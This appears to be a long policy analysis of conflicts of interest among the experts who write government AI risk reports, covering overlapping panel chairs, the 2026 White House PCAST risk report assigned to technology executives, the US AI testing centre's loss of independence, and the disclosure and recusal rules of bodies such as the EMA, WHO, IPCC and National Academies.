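The best argument for appointing the same experts to several panels is the shortage of experts outside the companies. A government that excluded everyone who had advised another government would be left with less experienced people or company employees. Experts also learn from this work. Someone who has drafted disclosure duties for the EU can tell California which ones companies said they could not meet, and can warn when two governments are about to ask for the same information in incompatible formats. Bommasani was in a position to do this in 2025, when he was writing for the EU and California at the same time.

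Well-known experts are also easier to check for conflicts of interest. Journalists have looked closely at Bengio's affiliations because he holds so many posts, and his opinions are easy to find. Little-known nominees on the British list might have equally strong interests.

The main drawback of shared authors is that they make the reports less independent of one another. Politicians and journalists often treat agreement between several expert reports as strong evidence, which it is if the authors reached their conclusions separately. Suppose that four panels each estimate the same risk, that their estimates are equally reliable, and that every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The average of n such estimates is then only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so four panels count as four if their estimates are uncorrelated but as 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5. Nobody has measured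 the real correlation for reports on AI, and the reports differ too much in purpose to fit the formula neatly. But it gives an idea of how quickly additional reports lose value as evidence when their authors have already agreed with each other on another panel.

Overlapping authors are only one source of this correlation. Experts who have never met may rely on the same papers, benchmarks and developer statements. Two panels with no members in common could therefore make the same mistakes, and replacing Bengio with another professor from the same field might do little to prevent this.

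Reputation increases the overlap. Kahl mentions the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", under which recognition brings further recognition. Britain cited Bengio's seat on a UN board when it made him Chair in 2023, and it intended the report to inform another UN body, on which Dignum later served. That body recommended the scientific panel that Bengio now co-chairs. Kahl notes that outsiders cannot tell whether each appointment rested on a fresh assessment of the candidates or on trust in the previous committee's judgement.

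The overlap matters more among chairs than among members. Ravindran, Ludermir and Schölkopf advised on the British report without control over its wording, and each is one of forty members of the UN panel. Bengio had the final say over the British report and co-chairs the UN panel. A government or international body worried about correlated judgement could keep most of the shared expertise by inviting the same people as members and advisers but choosing a different chair.

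## 2026: a White House risk report assigned to technology executives and investors

On 15 October 2026, a White House task force agreed to commission the latest American report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The council's members include the heads of Meta and of the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, and one of its two chairs is a venture capitalist. None of the experts who appear repeatedly on the international panels is a member.

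### What the task force asked for

President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he named the task force the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting and asked the council to evaluate AI risk in three areas:

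1. Cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure.
2. Biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those that can do both good and harm.
3. Model control and accountability.

The charter gives the task force 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027 if they began with that meeting. California's group had more than twice as long. Within the 120 days the task force must also send Trump its own report, covering the possible consequences of excessive regulation as well as the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The White House has not published a separate deadline for the council, but the task force could hardly use the council's findings if they arrived after the 120 days.

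Some of the report's conclusions may already be settled. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would rely mainly on industry to manage AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Whether companies can be trusted to control their own models is presumably a large part of "model control and accountability". The charter reportedly allows the task force to consider legally requiring AI labs to tell the government about breaches. But officials discussed no new laws at the first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

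The council does not seem to have published a draft. On 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, Rowe (2026) reported the cancellation of a panel in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*. The panel is almost certainly PCAST, since both men sit on it. Rowe also called the cancellation a delay, so officials probably cancelled a meeting rather than the whole council. Two days later, the Associated Press published a White House statement that still described the risk report as commissioned.

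### How the members got their seats

Trump re-established the council by executive order in January 2025. The order allows up to 24 members, including the President's science adviser and his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The President appoints the rest from outside the federal government, and they must have "diverse perspectives", according to the Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. There is no open call, and the Senate does not vote on the appointees. Governor Newsom chose his three co-leads in a similar way.

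The White House announced the first thirteen appointments to the council on 25 March 2026 (*President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). It said it would name more people "in the near future" (FedScoop, *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*), but it does not appear to have done so by early November. The co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and the investor David Sacks, who gave up his post as Trump's AI and crypto adviser earlier in the year, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

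Trump picked these executives and investors almost seven months before anyone asked them to assess risk. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reported that Sacks wrote in March that the council would help ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. Executives and investors are a natural choice for that job, but a much stranger one for judging how dangerous their own industry is, which the task force later assigned them to do.

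The trade publication R&D World (2026) collected most of the business ties in the table. The last column is a judgement based on the report's three subjects.

| Member | Main post | Stake in AI | Would the report cover the member's firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Meta develops AI models and uses AI to rank advertisements | Yes, as a model developer |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google | Google develops models and sells cloud computing | Yes, as a developer and cloud provider |
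| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle | Oracle has an infrastructure deal with OpenAI worth over $300 billion in five years | Yes, as a cloud provider |
| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair of Oracle | Same as Ellison | Yes, as a cloud provider |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | The firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral | Yes, through the developers it has backed |
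| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Data centres and AI bring in nearly 90% of Nvidia's $216 billion revenue | Indirectly, as a supplier to developers |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of AMD | AMD sells AI chips; its data-centre revenue was $16.6 billion | Indirectly, as a supplier |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive of Dell Technologies | Dell has over $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers | Indirectly, as a supplier |
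| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive of Oklo, a nuclear power company | Oklo has a 1.2-gigawatt deal with Meta to power data centres | Possibly, as energy infrastructure |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Demand for electricity from data centres helps the company raise money | Unlikely |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of Coinbase | He co-founded Paradigm, a fund that invests in crypto and AI | Possibly, through Paradigm's investments |
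| David Friedberg | Head of The Production Board, an investment firm | The firm invests in farm technology and biotechnology | Possibly, on biosecurity |
| John Martinis | Physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara | None obvious; he co-founded a quantum computing company | Unlikely |

### What the members' companies stand to lose

Five of the thirteen members lead, co-founded or invest through firms that the report would have to discuss. If the council recommended that developers must prove their models safe before releasing them, the requirement would apply to Meta and Google. It would also apply to OpenAI and xAI, in which Andreessen's firm has invested. His firm also campaigned against SB 1047 in California, so he has an intellectual commitment on the issue as well as a financial interest.

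Oracle's interest is less visible but possibly as large. The company needs OpenAI to keep buying computing power, though it does not need to build the best model itself. A rule that made OpenAI pause or shrink its training runs could cost Oracle far more than complying with any rule aimed at cloud companies. Oracle holds two of the thirteen seats, and no other company has more than one. Catz also sat on the 2018 commission.

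Any slowdown would reduce sales at Nvidia, AMD and Dell, so all three would lose if the report recommended one, even though Nvidia and AMD compete with each other. The three companies' customers include almost every frontier developer, so they might also hesitate to offend any of those customers.

Some of these interests could favour emphasising the danger. Google and Oracle sell security along with their cloud services, and a frightening chapter on cyberattacks could bring them customers. Large developers can afford compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business, though Andreessen's fund owns stakes in both large developers and start-ups. The members therefore seem more likely to favour remedies that the companies could run themselves or sell to others than to simply call AI safe.

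The members' fortunes attracted much of the attention. Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Huang were worth a combined $874 billion on 30 March, according to R&D World, which used Bloomberg's estimates. The seriousness of each member's conflict of interest depends on how much of their fortune is tied to AI, rather than on its size. Nearly all of Huang's is. A person with $1 million, all of it in one AI start-up, could have a more serious conflict than a billionaire with widely diversified investments.

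### How the rules on advisers apply

The January 2025 order gives the energy secretary the President's duties under FACA, the law on open and balanced advisory committees, but only "insofar as" FACA applies to the council, according to the White House's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). That September, Trump removed most of the doubt about whether FACA applies by continuing the council in an order that lists it among the advisory committees assigned to the Energy Department, according to the Federal Register (2025). FACA's openness rules should therefore apply to the full council, but a working group that only drafts text for the council can normally meet in private, as long as the full council then debates the draft.

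The rules for individual members depend on their legal status. Members who give the government their own judgement are usually special government employees, who are subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest statute. Members who speak for an industry can instead serve as "representatives", who are not subject to the statute and do not have to file the usual disclosure form. Trump's order provides for "distinguished individuals and representatives", which allows either status. Scientific advisers are normally special government employees, and the thirteen probably are too, but the White House does not seem to have confirmed it.

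If they are, the statute could affect the risk report more than it affected the 2018 commission's work. Eric Schmidt could take part in recommending more money for AI research because that was broad policy. But only a few companies develop frontier models, so a duty to report breaches that applied only to them might count as a "particular matter". An exemption lets advisory committee members take part in some such matters when their interest comes from their job, but it does not cover shares in their employer.

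Zuckerberg would then have to obtain a waiver or stay out of the discussion, since he is not going to sell his stake in Meta. Brin would be in a similar position. If the council kept to general statements, such as "AI makes cyberattacks easier", nobody would have to withdraw. The law thus unintentionally gives members a reason to keep their recommendations vague.

No waivers or disclosure forms for the thirteen appear to be public, and there appears to be no lawsuit or formal ethics complaint about the council. The White House has previously released waivers, including those Sacks received in 2025, which let him work on crypto and AI policy as AI czar despite his investments. For some members, securities law makes more information public than ethics law does. DeWitte must report his dealings in Oklo shares because the company is listed, so the value of his stake can be calculated, and it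 was about $513 million in late March. Andreessen's fund is private, so there is no equivalent record of what he would gain or lose.

### Critics of the council

Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticized the appointments soon after Trump made them. "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest," she told the chemistry magazine C&EN, in a statement quoted by R&D World. She added that nearly all the appointees had a direct financial stake in the policies they would advise on.

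Jones is right about the members' financial stakes, since eleven of the thirteen run, co-founded or invest through businesses that gain when AI grows. She is less fair about their credentials. Martinis shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the National Academy of Engineering. Her statement came more than six months before the task force commissioned the risk report, so it concerned the council in general.

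Other critics suspected that the appointments rewarded political support, because Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. A donation was evidently not enough, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same amount and was not appointed, according to R&D World's *7 of 13* (2026). The article mainly argued that one group within Silicon Valley had captured the council. Sacks and Kratsios are former associates of the investor Peter Thiel, and Sacks presents a podcast with Friedberg. These ties are weak evidence that the whole council was captured, because Zuckerberg and Brin run or founded rival companies and Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison in 2024. They are better evidence about the co-chairs, who will have more say over the report than anyone else.

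Sacks co-chairs the council that will write the report and is an external participant in the task force that will receive it. In June he was among the advisers who warned that overzealous testing of models could slow their deployment. When Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, Sacks backed the idea but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He seems to accept that there is some danger and to prefer that companies, rather than the government, deal with it.

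Democrats in Congress have said more about secrecy and the lack of legislation than about conflicts of interest. Before Trump appointed anyone, Foushee and other House Democrats complained in a letter that there was no recent public record of the council's membership or progress. After he launched the task force, Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public-relations exercise. Rowe described the Democrats' midterm victories as sweeping. If they control committees in the new Congress, they will be able to demand documents. The new Congress will meet in January, about a month before the task force's deadline.

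### The case for executives, and the Biden comparison

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), the administration wanted a council of leading scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government to give evidence-based advice. There is a decent practical argument for involving industry members in the report on AI risk. The people who run large data centres know which attacks they face and which protections work, and outsiders cannot easily find out. A chief executive, unlike a professor, can also promise that the company will act on a recommendation.

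Executives also sat on the council under earlier presidents. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), the minutes of an April 2024 meeting, lists 28 members of President Biden's council. Su was already a member, as were William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, and Phil Venables, who ran security at Google Cloud. An objection in principle to AI companies having seats would therefore apply to Biden's council too.

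But those four made up a seventh of Biden's council, while seven of Trump's thirteen members come from companies that sell chips, servers, cloud services or AI models. Twenty of Biden's 30 appointees belonged to the National Academies, according to R&D World. Taylor found that in Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Martinis is now the only university scientist, and he also has a company.

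The seniority of the industry members matters as well as their number. Those chosen by earlier presidents were mostly heads of research and chief technology officers, according to Taylor. Dally had a job and presumably shares at Nvidia, but he did not run the company, and he could discuss the risks of AI as a scientist without the press reporting his remarks as Nvidia's position. Huang can't really do that, because investors would treat it as news about Nvidia if he agreed in public that frontier models were dangerous.

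The expertise argument is also weakest on biosecurity, one of the three subjects. Biden's council included physicians such as Lisa Cooper and Sue Desmond-Hellmann. The closest experience among the current members is Friedberg's biotechnology investments and Ehrsam's neurotechnology start-up, and neither has much to do with whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Trump could fill some of the nine empty seats with specialists, and the co-chairs could set up a technical group of outsiders, as earlier councils did. Even then, the thirteen current members are busy and have 120 days, so other people will probably write most of the text, and the public does not yet know who.

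### Who could supply independent evidence

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) already tests frontier models and would be the obvious source of evidence that does not come from the companies. But it is small and has lost much of its independence from the White House over the past year.

In April, the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the staff to stop publishing their assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director left after a few months. On 12 October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior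 officials of the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed that the two men had by then been helping to manage the centre for about six months.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, later told the Associated Press (AP) that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. They may have been describing the same change. The AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, added that the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. The head of the US centre's parent institute is its acting director.

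Kratsios therefore co-chairs the council that will write the risk report and helps supervise the government's main source of test results. This could help the council, because the centre's staff still test models and a co-chair who oversees them can get their unpublished findings to the authors quickly. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department prompted the move, and some people told the Associated Press that the move might bring the centre more prominence and money.

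However, outsiders could not check how the council used those findings, because the centre no longer publishes. If the centre found that a member's model was easy to misuse and the council left this out, nobody outside the government would know. Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that officials might change or tone down results to please the industry. There is no evidence that they have done so. The centre was always part of the executive branch, and publication was its main protection against that kind of pressure.

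OpenAI has also asked the government to strengthen the centre, even though the centre tests its models. Developers may prefer engineers they know to security officials who could delay a release. Their support shows that the companies and the White House do not always want the same thing, but it does not prove that the centre is lenient with them.

Private evaluators, which both Altman and Amodei have promoted, are an alternative. But the companies decide how much access these evaluators get and can stop working with them. Evaluators' methods can also miss risks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who recently co-wrote a paper on testing AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get that right and still make a serious mistake on the way. A council that relied on such scores would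 underestimate the risks of agents even if every evaluator were honest.

The council also has fewer federal scientists to consult than its predecessors had. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that hundreds of outside experts who advised federal agencies have lost their posts since Trump returned to office. The council's authors can still use published research, including the British-run International AI Safety Report, but they would need someone to tell them what has happened inside the companies since it was published. For now, the people best placed to do so are members of the council or their suppliers and customers.

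## Disclosure, recusal and review: the safeguards proposed and whether they work

Drug regulators face the same difficulty as the White House council. The people who know most about a new medicine have often worked for the company that makes it, and a regulator that avoids all of them will get worse advice. Health and climate bodies have been writing rules on such conflicts for decades, and a government commissioning a report on frontier AI could borrow most of those rules.

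### How four established bodies handle experts' interests

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, is the most open of the four. It publishes every expert's declaration of interests and CV in a searchable online database. Under a policy applied since May 2025 (European Medicines Agency, 2024), the agency assigns each declaration one of three levels: direct interests, indirect interests or none. Before each meeting or assessment, staff decide what the expert may do, based on the kind of interest, how recent it is, and whether the expert would be advising or deciding. The agency also publishes the minutes of its scientific committees, which list any restrictions on members.

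An expert who works for a drug company, advises one on general matters or owns shares in one cannot take part at all. The policy counts shares of any value but exempts diversified funds that someone else manages. Former employees and consultants face restrictions for three years, including a ban on chairing a scientific committee. But restrictions based on shares end as soon as the expert sells them.

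Sometimes the few people with the necessary knowledge all have conflicts. The agency can then call one as an "expert witness", who gives evidence with the company present but takes no part in the committee's discussion or conclusions.

The World Health Organization collects a confidential form and a CV from each expert before it issues an invitation. Under WHO guidelines, the unit organising the work compares the two documents and consults the ethics office in doubtful cases. Officials weigh any interest they find against the protections available, and try to judge how a well-informed "reasonable person on the street" would see it. They can let the expert take part and announce the interest, keep them out of some discussions or decisions, or exclude them. If the expert takes part, WHO must summarise the interest in its report, although the form stays secret. Under a weaker publishing rule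 in the staff manual, WHO "may" disclose the interests if the director-general thinks this would serve the organisation (WHO, 2017).

WHO also publishes the names and short biographies of proposed experts at least two weeks before they first meet, so that outsiders can point out anything a candidate has left off her form. WHO's *Public Notice* for a group on the health risks of radio waves shows some weaknesses in this procedure. Candidates write their own biographies, and WHO does not vouch for them. WHO also reserves the right to give a candidate the name of anyone who comments on her, which might discourage a junior researcher from writing in.

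The climate panel, the IPCC (2024), keeps nearly everything private. Before starting work, each lead author fills in a form covering jobs, consulting, research money, investments and patents. The elected bureau of the author's working group decides whether the author has a conflict that they cannot resolve by steps such as selling shares or withdrawing from a discussion. A standing committee of the IPCC's elected leaders and two legal experts from its parent organisations handles appeals, difficult cases and the leaders' own forms. Members may not judge their own cases.

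In exceptional circumstances the committee can let an author with an unresolved conflict continue, if the author's contribution is unique and the committee thinks it can manage the conflict. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting the author continue. The public therefore learns only about the conflicts the committee has allowed. The IPCC destroys the other disclosure forms five years after the end of the assessment cycle.

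The US National Academies allow a similar exception to their exclusion rule when they cannot find a qualified person without a conflict. They must disclose such an "unavoidable" conflict on their website when they form the committee, and again in the report. Unlike the EMA's expert witness, the conflicted member helps write the conclusions. The law, as quoted by the US government's Office of Research Integrity, requires the Academies only to use their "best efforts" to avoid conflicts and balance their committees.

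| Body | Who decides | What the public sees | What an irreplaceable expert with a conflict may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Agency staff, before each activity | Every expert's declaration and CV, and restrictions in committee minutes | Give evidence, then leave |
| World Health Organization | The unit organising the work, with advice from the ethics office | Names and biographies in advance, relevant interests in the report | Attend part of the meeting, or stay out of the decision |
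| IPCC | The working group's bureau, or the conflicts committee | Only the conflicts that the committee tolerates | Remain an author |
| US National Academies | The Academies themselves | Unavoidable conflicts, plus ties and published positions from the past five years | Serve as a member |

### Whether people follow the rules

The National Academies have broken their own standards several times. Six of the 20 members of a panel on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the Academies did not disclose in the report, according to a PLOS ONE study described in BioEdge's *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims*. In 2017 the Academies began to print members' conflicts in the reports, according to Ashley Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*.

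Four years later, printing conflicts in the reports had not solved the problem. POGO found that at least seven of the 14 members of the Academies' drug-pricing committee had past or current ties to drug companies that its February 2021 report left out. One was earning $875 an hour as an expert witness for Merck while he served. Two others had "unavoidable" conflicts that the Academies disclosed, bringing the total with industry ties to at least nine. The committee advised Congress not to require drug companies to refund the cost of medicine wasted because their vials were too large.

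The policy the Academies adopted that September would disqualify the expert witness if his client had a direct financial interest in the committee's work, and would require disclosure of many of the older ties. This is an improvement, but it depends on members filling in their forms correctly and the Academies reading them carefully.

The European Medicines Agency's *Annual Report on Independence* (2026) has the best figures on whether these safeguards work, because the agency checks its own system every year. In 2025 it compared the declarations of 934 new experts with their CVs and found errors in 46, or 4.9%. Fifteen of those experts had left out a recent job, consultancy or clinical trial for a company. The agency later checked a random sample of 225 members of its committees and other groups and found 23 problems, mostly inconsistencies between documents. None of these problems had let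 an expert with a competing interest take part in a meeting or discussion that the rules barred them from.

These results are good, although the agency was assessing its own work. Its checks also rely heavily on the expert's CV and earlier declarations, so they would probably miss an interest that appears in none of these documents. In two other cases that year, the agency learned that experts had failed to declare interests that should have disqualified them. One expert gave up the interest and the other stopped working for the agency, which decided that neither had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

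Bodies that write treatment guidelines for doctors do much worse. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that, of 41 such bodies that said most of a committee's members must be free of conflicts, 25 had issued at least one guideline whose authors mostly had ties to biomedical companies. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 Danish guidelines and found that 135 of the 254 authors had conflicts, but only one guideline contained a statement about them.

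Disclosure alone also doesn't show what anyone did about the conflict. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* examined 110 guidelines, and the producers of only seven explained how they managed conflicts. WHO's reporting also has room for improvement, according to *Reporting of declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines can be further improved*, a study of 176 of its guidelines.

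In medicine, researchers and watchdogs can check declarations against other records, such as Open Payments, the US government's public database of drug company payments to doctors. There is no such database for AI companies or for the foundations that fund AI safety research. If a government published its AI experts' declarations, journalists would struggle to spot omissions, especially consulting fees or shares in private start-ups.

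### Balance, outside review and dissent

Under IPCC rules, an author's strong opinion is not a conflict of interest, but the people choosing authors must look for colleagues who disagree. At WHO, officials should also aim for a majority of experts with no real or perceived conflict, and must ensure that the chair has none.

Balance is harder to check than a shareholding because someone must decide which disagreements matter. The consumer group CSPI reported serious breaches of the Academies' rules on both balance and conflicts of interest. On frontier AI, a government might appoint an industry researcher and a researcher worried about extinction, and think it had covered the range of opinion. People who study discrimination by existing systems would disagree, as they did over the EU's Code of Practice.

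The chair's influence can also make a report less balanced. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a reporting standard for medical consensus panels, suggests that a group rather than one person should make the main decisions, which dilutes any single leader's interests. In the British-run AI safety report, however, the Chair has the final word on the text. This makes him more accountable for the report but also makes it more dependent on his judgement.

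Outside review can catch errors and slanted passages, whatever their cause. The IPCC has the most thorough system. Experts and governments comment on successive drafts, authors must respond to every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and responses. The physical-science volume of its latest assessment drew more than 78,000 comments. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, whereas the UN's AI panel must report every year. He adds that the panel's shorter thematic briefs will get even less scrutiny.

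A panel with less time can keep a similar public record without years of review. When the European Medicines Agency (EMA) revised its policy on competing interests, it published the submissions it had received in *Overview of comments received on the draft revision of EMA's Policy* (2024), and a separate summary with its feedback. Anyone can therefore compare what the drug industry asked for with the final text. California's group published its main changes but not the comments or the names of the people who sent them. If the EU had published each company's comments on the Code with the chairs' replies, campaigners would not have needed confidential papers to find out that Google and Microsoft had asked for the same edit.

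Review has limits too, because authors often choose reviewers they know, and reviewers can only react to a draft. They may notice a missing subject, but by then the authors have little time to add it.

Recorded dissent can show what happened inside a group. The British rules allow a national nominee to print an objection, and South Africa's panel on AI policy goes further. Its chair, Benjamin Rosman, told TechCentral that members may disagree in public and criticise anything they saw during the process, according to Head Topics' summary of the interview, *Expert Panel Warns AI Will Cost Many Jobs*. Government officials write the policy itself, with the State Security Agency on the drafting team, and are free to ignore the panel's advice. Public statements by members may therefore be the only way for outsiders to learn what advice the officials rejected.

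A government that lets panel members dissent risks only embarrassment. A co-author's objection made at the time is also a rare kind of evidence that can link an interest to a conclusion. But this safeguard only works if someone on the panel disagrees and can say so without risking too much. A junior researcher who hopes for a place on the next panel has a reason to stay quiet, and so does a member whose employer sells to the government.

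Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish how it settles disagreements, what level of agreement counts as consensus, and records of its deliberations. In its preliminary report, the panel noted only that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues also propose a standing conflicts committee with rules on recusal, pooled funding that no single donor can tie to a particular report, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that supports them. The funding and firewall proposals are useful because they address problems that panel members' declarations of interest would not solve.

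### Jobs and campaigns afterwards

An expert can also have an interest in a job that she does not yet hold. The EMA requires its members to report immediately if they intend to work for a company, even before signing a contract, and then bars them from all its activities. Two members reported such plans in 2025, and both had to stop their EMA work at once. The IPCC draws the line slightly later, counting a pending job application as an interest but not the possibility that someone might apply one day.

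Neither rule stops anyone from taking the job. Banning people from taking it for a year or two would be stronger, and might make sense for a well-paid commissioner with access to company secrets. It would be hard to justify for an unpaid chair of a drafting group, who needs to earn a living and might refuse to serve. Restrictions on campaigning would also have to be limited, because governments generally want authors to explain their reports in public. A rule against speaking about the subject would be absurd, but a temporary ban on paid lobbying about it would be defensible.

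Among the AI cases, these rules apply most clearly to Mark Beall's super PAC. A ban on paid lobbying might have delayed it. If the State Department had asked Beall about his plans, it would have learned of the super PAC before he finished the Gladstone report, and officials could then have asked whether any future donor had seen a draft.

### Does money change conclusions?

The best evidence that funding affects findings comes from drug trials. In 2017, Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded trials were roughly 1.3 times as likely as other trials to reach favourable results, and the ratio was the same for favourable conclusions. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an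 earlier edition, covering 48 papers, also found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms.

More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 85 of 106 trials (80%) funded jointly by industry and others. Some of the gap may arise because companies fund the trials they expect to succeed. Highly cited trials are also not representative, since trials of drugs that fail attract less attention.

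These results apply only partly to policy reports. Researchers can compare hundreds of trials on similar questions, but they cannot do this with government reports. The studies also measure the effect of who paid for the research, whereas in the AI cases the government usually paid for the report and the dispute was about the authors' other income. The closest parallel is in the evidence the reports use, since a panel that relies on developers' tests of their own models is relying on sponsored research, even if none of its members has a conflict of interest.

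Treatment guidelines resemble policy reports more closely than drug trials do, because a committee reads the evidence and makes a recommendation. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as likely when there were conflicts of interest. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be anything from a slight reduction to an increase of more than two-thirds. The estimate is about the same size as the one for drug trials but much less certain. It modestly supports the view that conflicts influence panels, but a sceptic need not change their mind much.

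Most of the available evidence on AI is about who pays for research, and much less is about whether the money changes anyone's advice. Oweke argues that heavy industry funding pushes AI research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which topics get studied, not about whether a professor with a Google grant recommends weaker rules than she otherwise would.

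The influence of philanthropic money is even harder to study, because foundations deliberately fund people who share their concerns. Researchers with grants from Open Philanthropy almost certainly worry more about catastrophic risk than other AI researchers do, but that would be true even if no grant had ever changed anyone's mind. A better study would track what the same researchers said before and after their first grant, and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed out. The foundations have the records needed to do this.

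### Does disclosure improve advice?

Disclosure can make advice worse in the laboratory. In the best-known experiment, published by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar up close.

Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if the volunteer did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if the volunteer did. Volunteers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they made bigger errors and earned less than those who did not know. Cain and his colleagues gave two likely reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and they may feel that a warning gives them permission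 to be biased. The three researchers found a similar effect in 2011, using estimates of house prices.

Later work is more encouraging, and suggests that having to disclose a conflict can lead people to avoid it. In experiments that Sunita Sah and Loewenstein published in 2014, advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. Similarly, when the EMA tightened its rules in 2025, the four members of its committees and other groups whose interests were no longer allowed all gave them up to keep their places.

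Disclosure may also do little because readers ignore it. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John, Loewenstein and two colleagues gave some of a medical journal's peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. The two groups rated the papers about equally. If disclosure does not change specialist reviewers' opinions of a paper, it seems unlikely to change a busy legislator's opinion of a report.

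The coin experiment is a poor model of a government report in other ways. The volunteers had one adviser, no second source and no way of finding out who had misled them before. A report's authors have colleagues, reputations and critics, and their declarations are read more often by journalists or opponents than by the minister. An author who expects journalists or opponents to read a declaration might be more careful. Still, the experiments are a good reason to doubt that a government has dealt with a conflict by publishing it. WHO also says in its guidelines that disclosure mitigates a conflict without eliminating it.

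### Should experts declare their opinions?

The established bodies disagree about intellectual commitments. Under the IPCC's policy, holding a view you believe to be correct is not a conflict of interest unless you stand to gain from it personally. The EMA's declaration covers companies and research organisations but not opinions. The National Academies do not treat a viewpoint as a conflict either, but they require members to list their recent published positions. POGO wants members to list every relevant statement, however old.

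According to a background paper that the IPCC (2018) put online, an outside review had suggested that the IPCC go further and consider looking for signs that an author had a "fixed position" on an issue. Looking for such signs was part of the Academies' approach at the time.

There are good arguments against declaring opinions. Published opinions are already public, and a long list of essays could distract readers from a shareholding declared on the same form. Officials could also use the list to exclude people who have criticised the government. This worry is plausible for AI, given the Trump administration's well-known quarrels with researchers it considers alarmist.

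A reader may not know where to look for an author's opinions. Few of the officials who received the Gladstone report would have searched LessWrong for its authors. Opinions are also more closely tied to careers in this field than in most. A researcher who stopped believing in catastrophic risk might lose her funder, her colleagues and the purpose of her institute, and an investor who came to support licensing might face similar losses.

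The WHO makes the most useful distinction. It expects experts to have opinions and does not treat public statements alone as a conflict of interest. But it may find one when an expert leads an organisation that has "publicly and repeatedly taken a fixed public position" on the question, because she could be expected to defend that position. Under that test, an essay about the paperclip thought experiment would not matter, but running a super PAC for AI safety laws or a venture firm that campaigns against them would. LawZero is a harder case because it is not mainly a campaign group, but it exists to build an alternative to a kind of AI that its founder considers dangerous.

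Whoever commissions a report on AI should probably ask prospective authors to list their main published positions and use the lists to choose a balanced group, as the Academies do. They should exclude someone only when that person's job requires them to maintain one of those positions.

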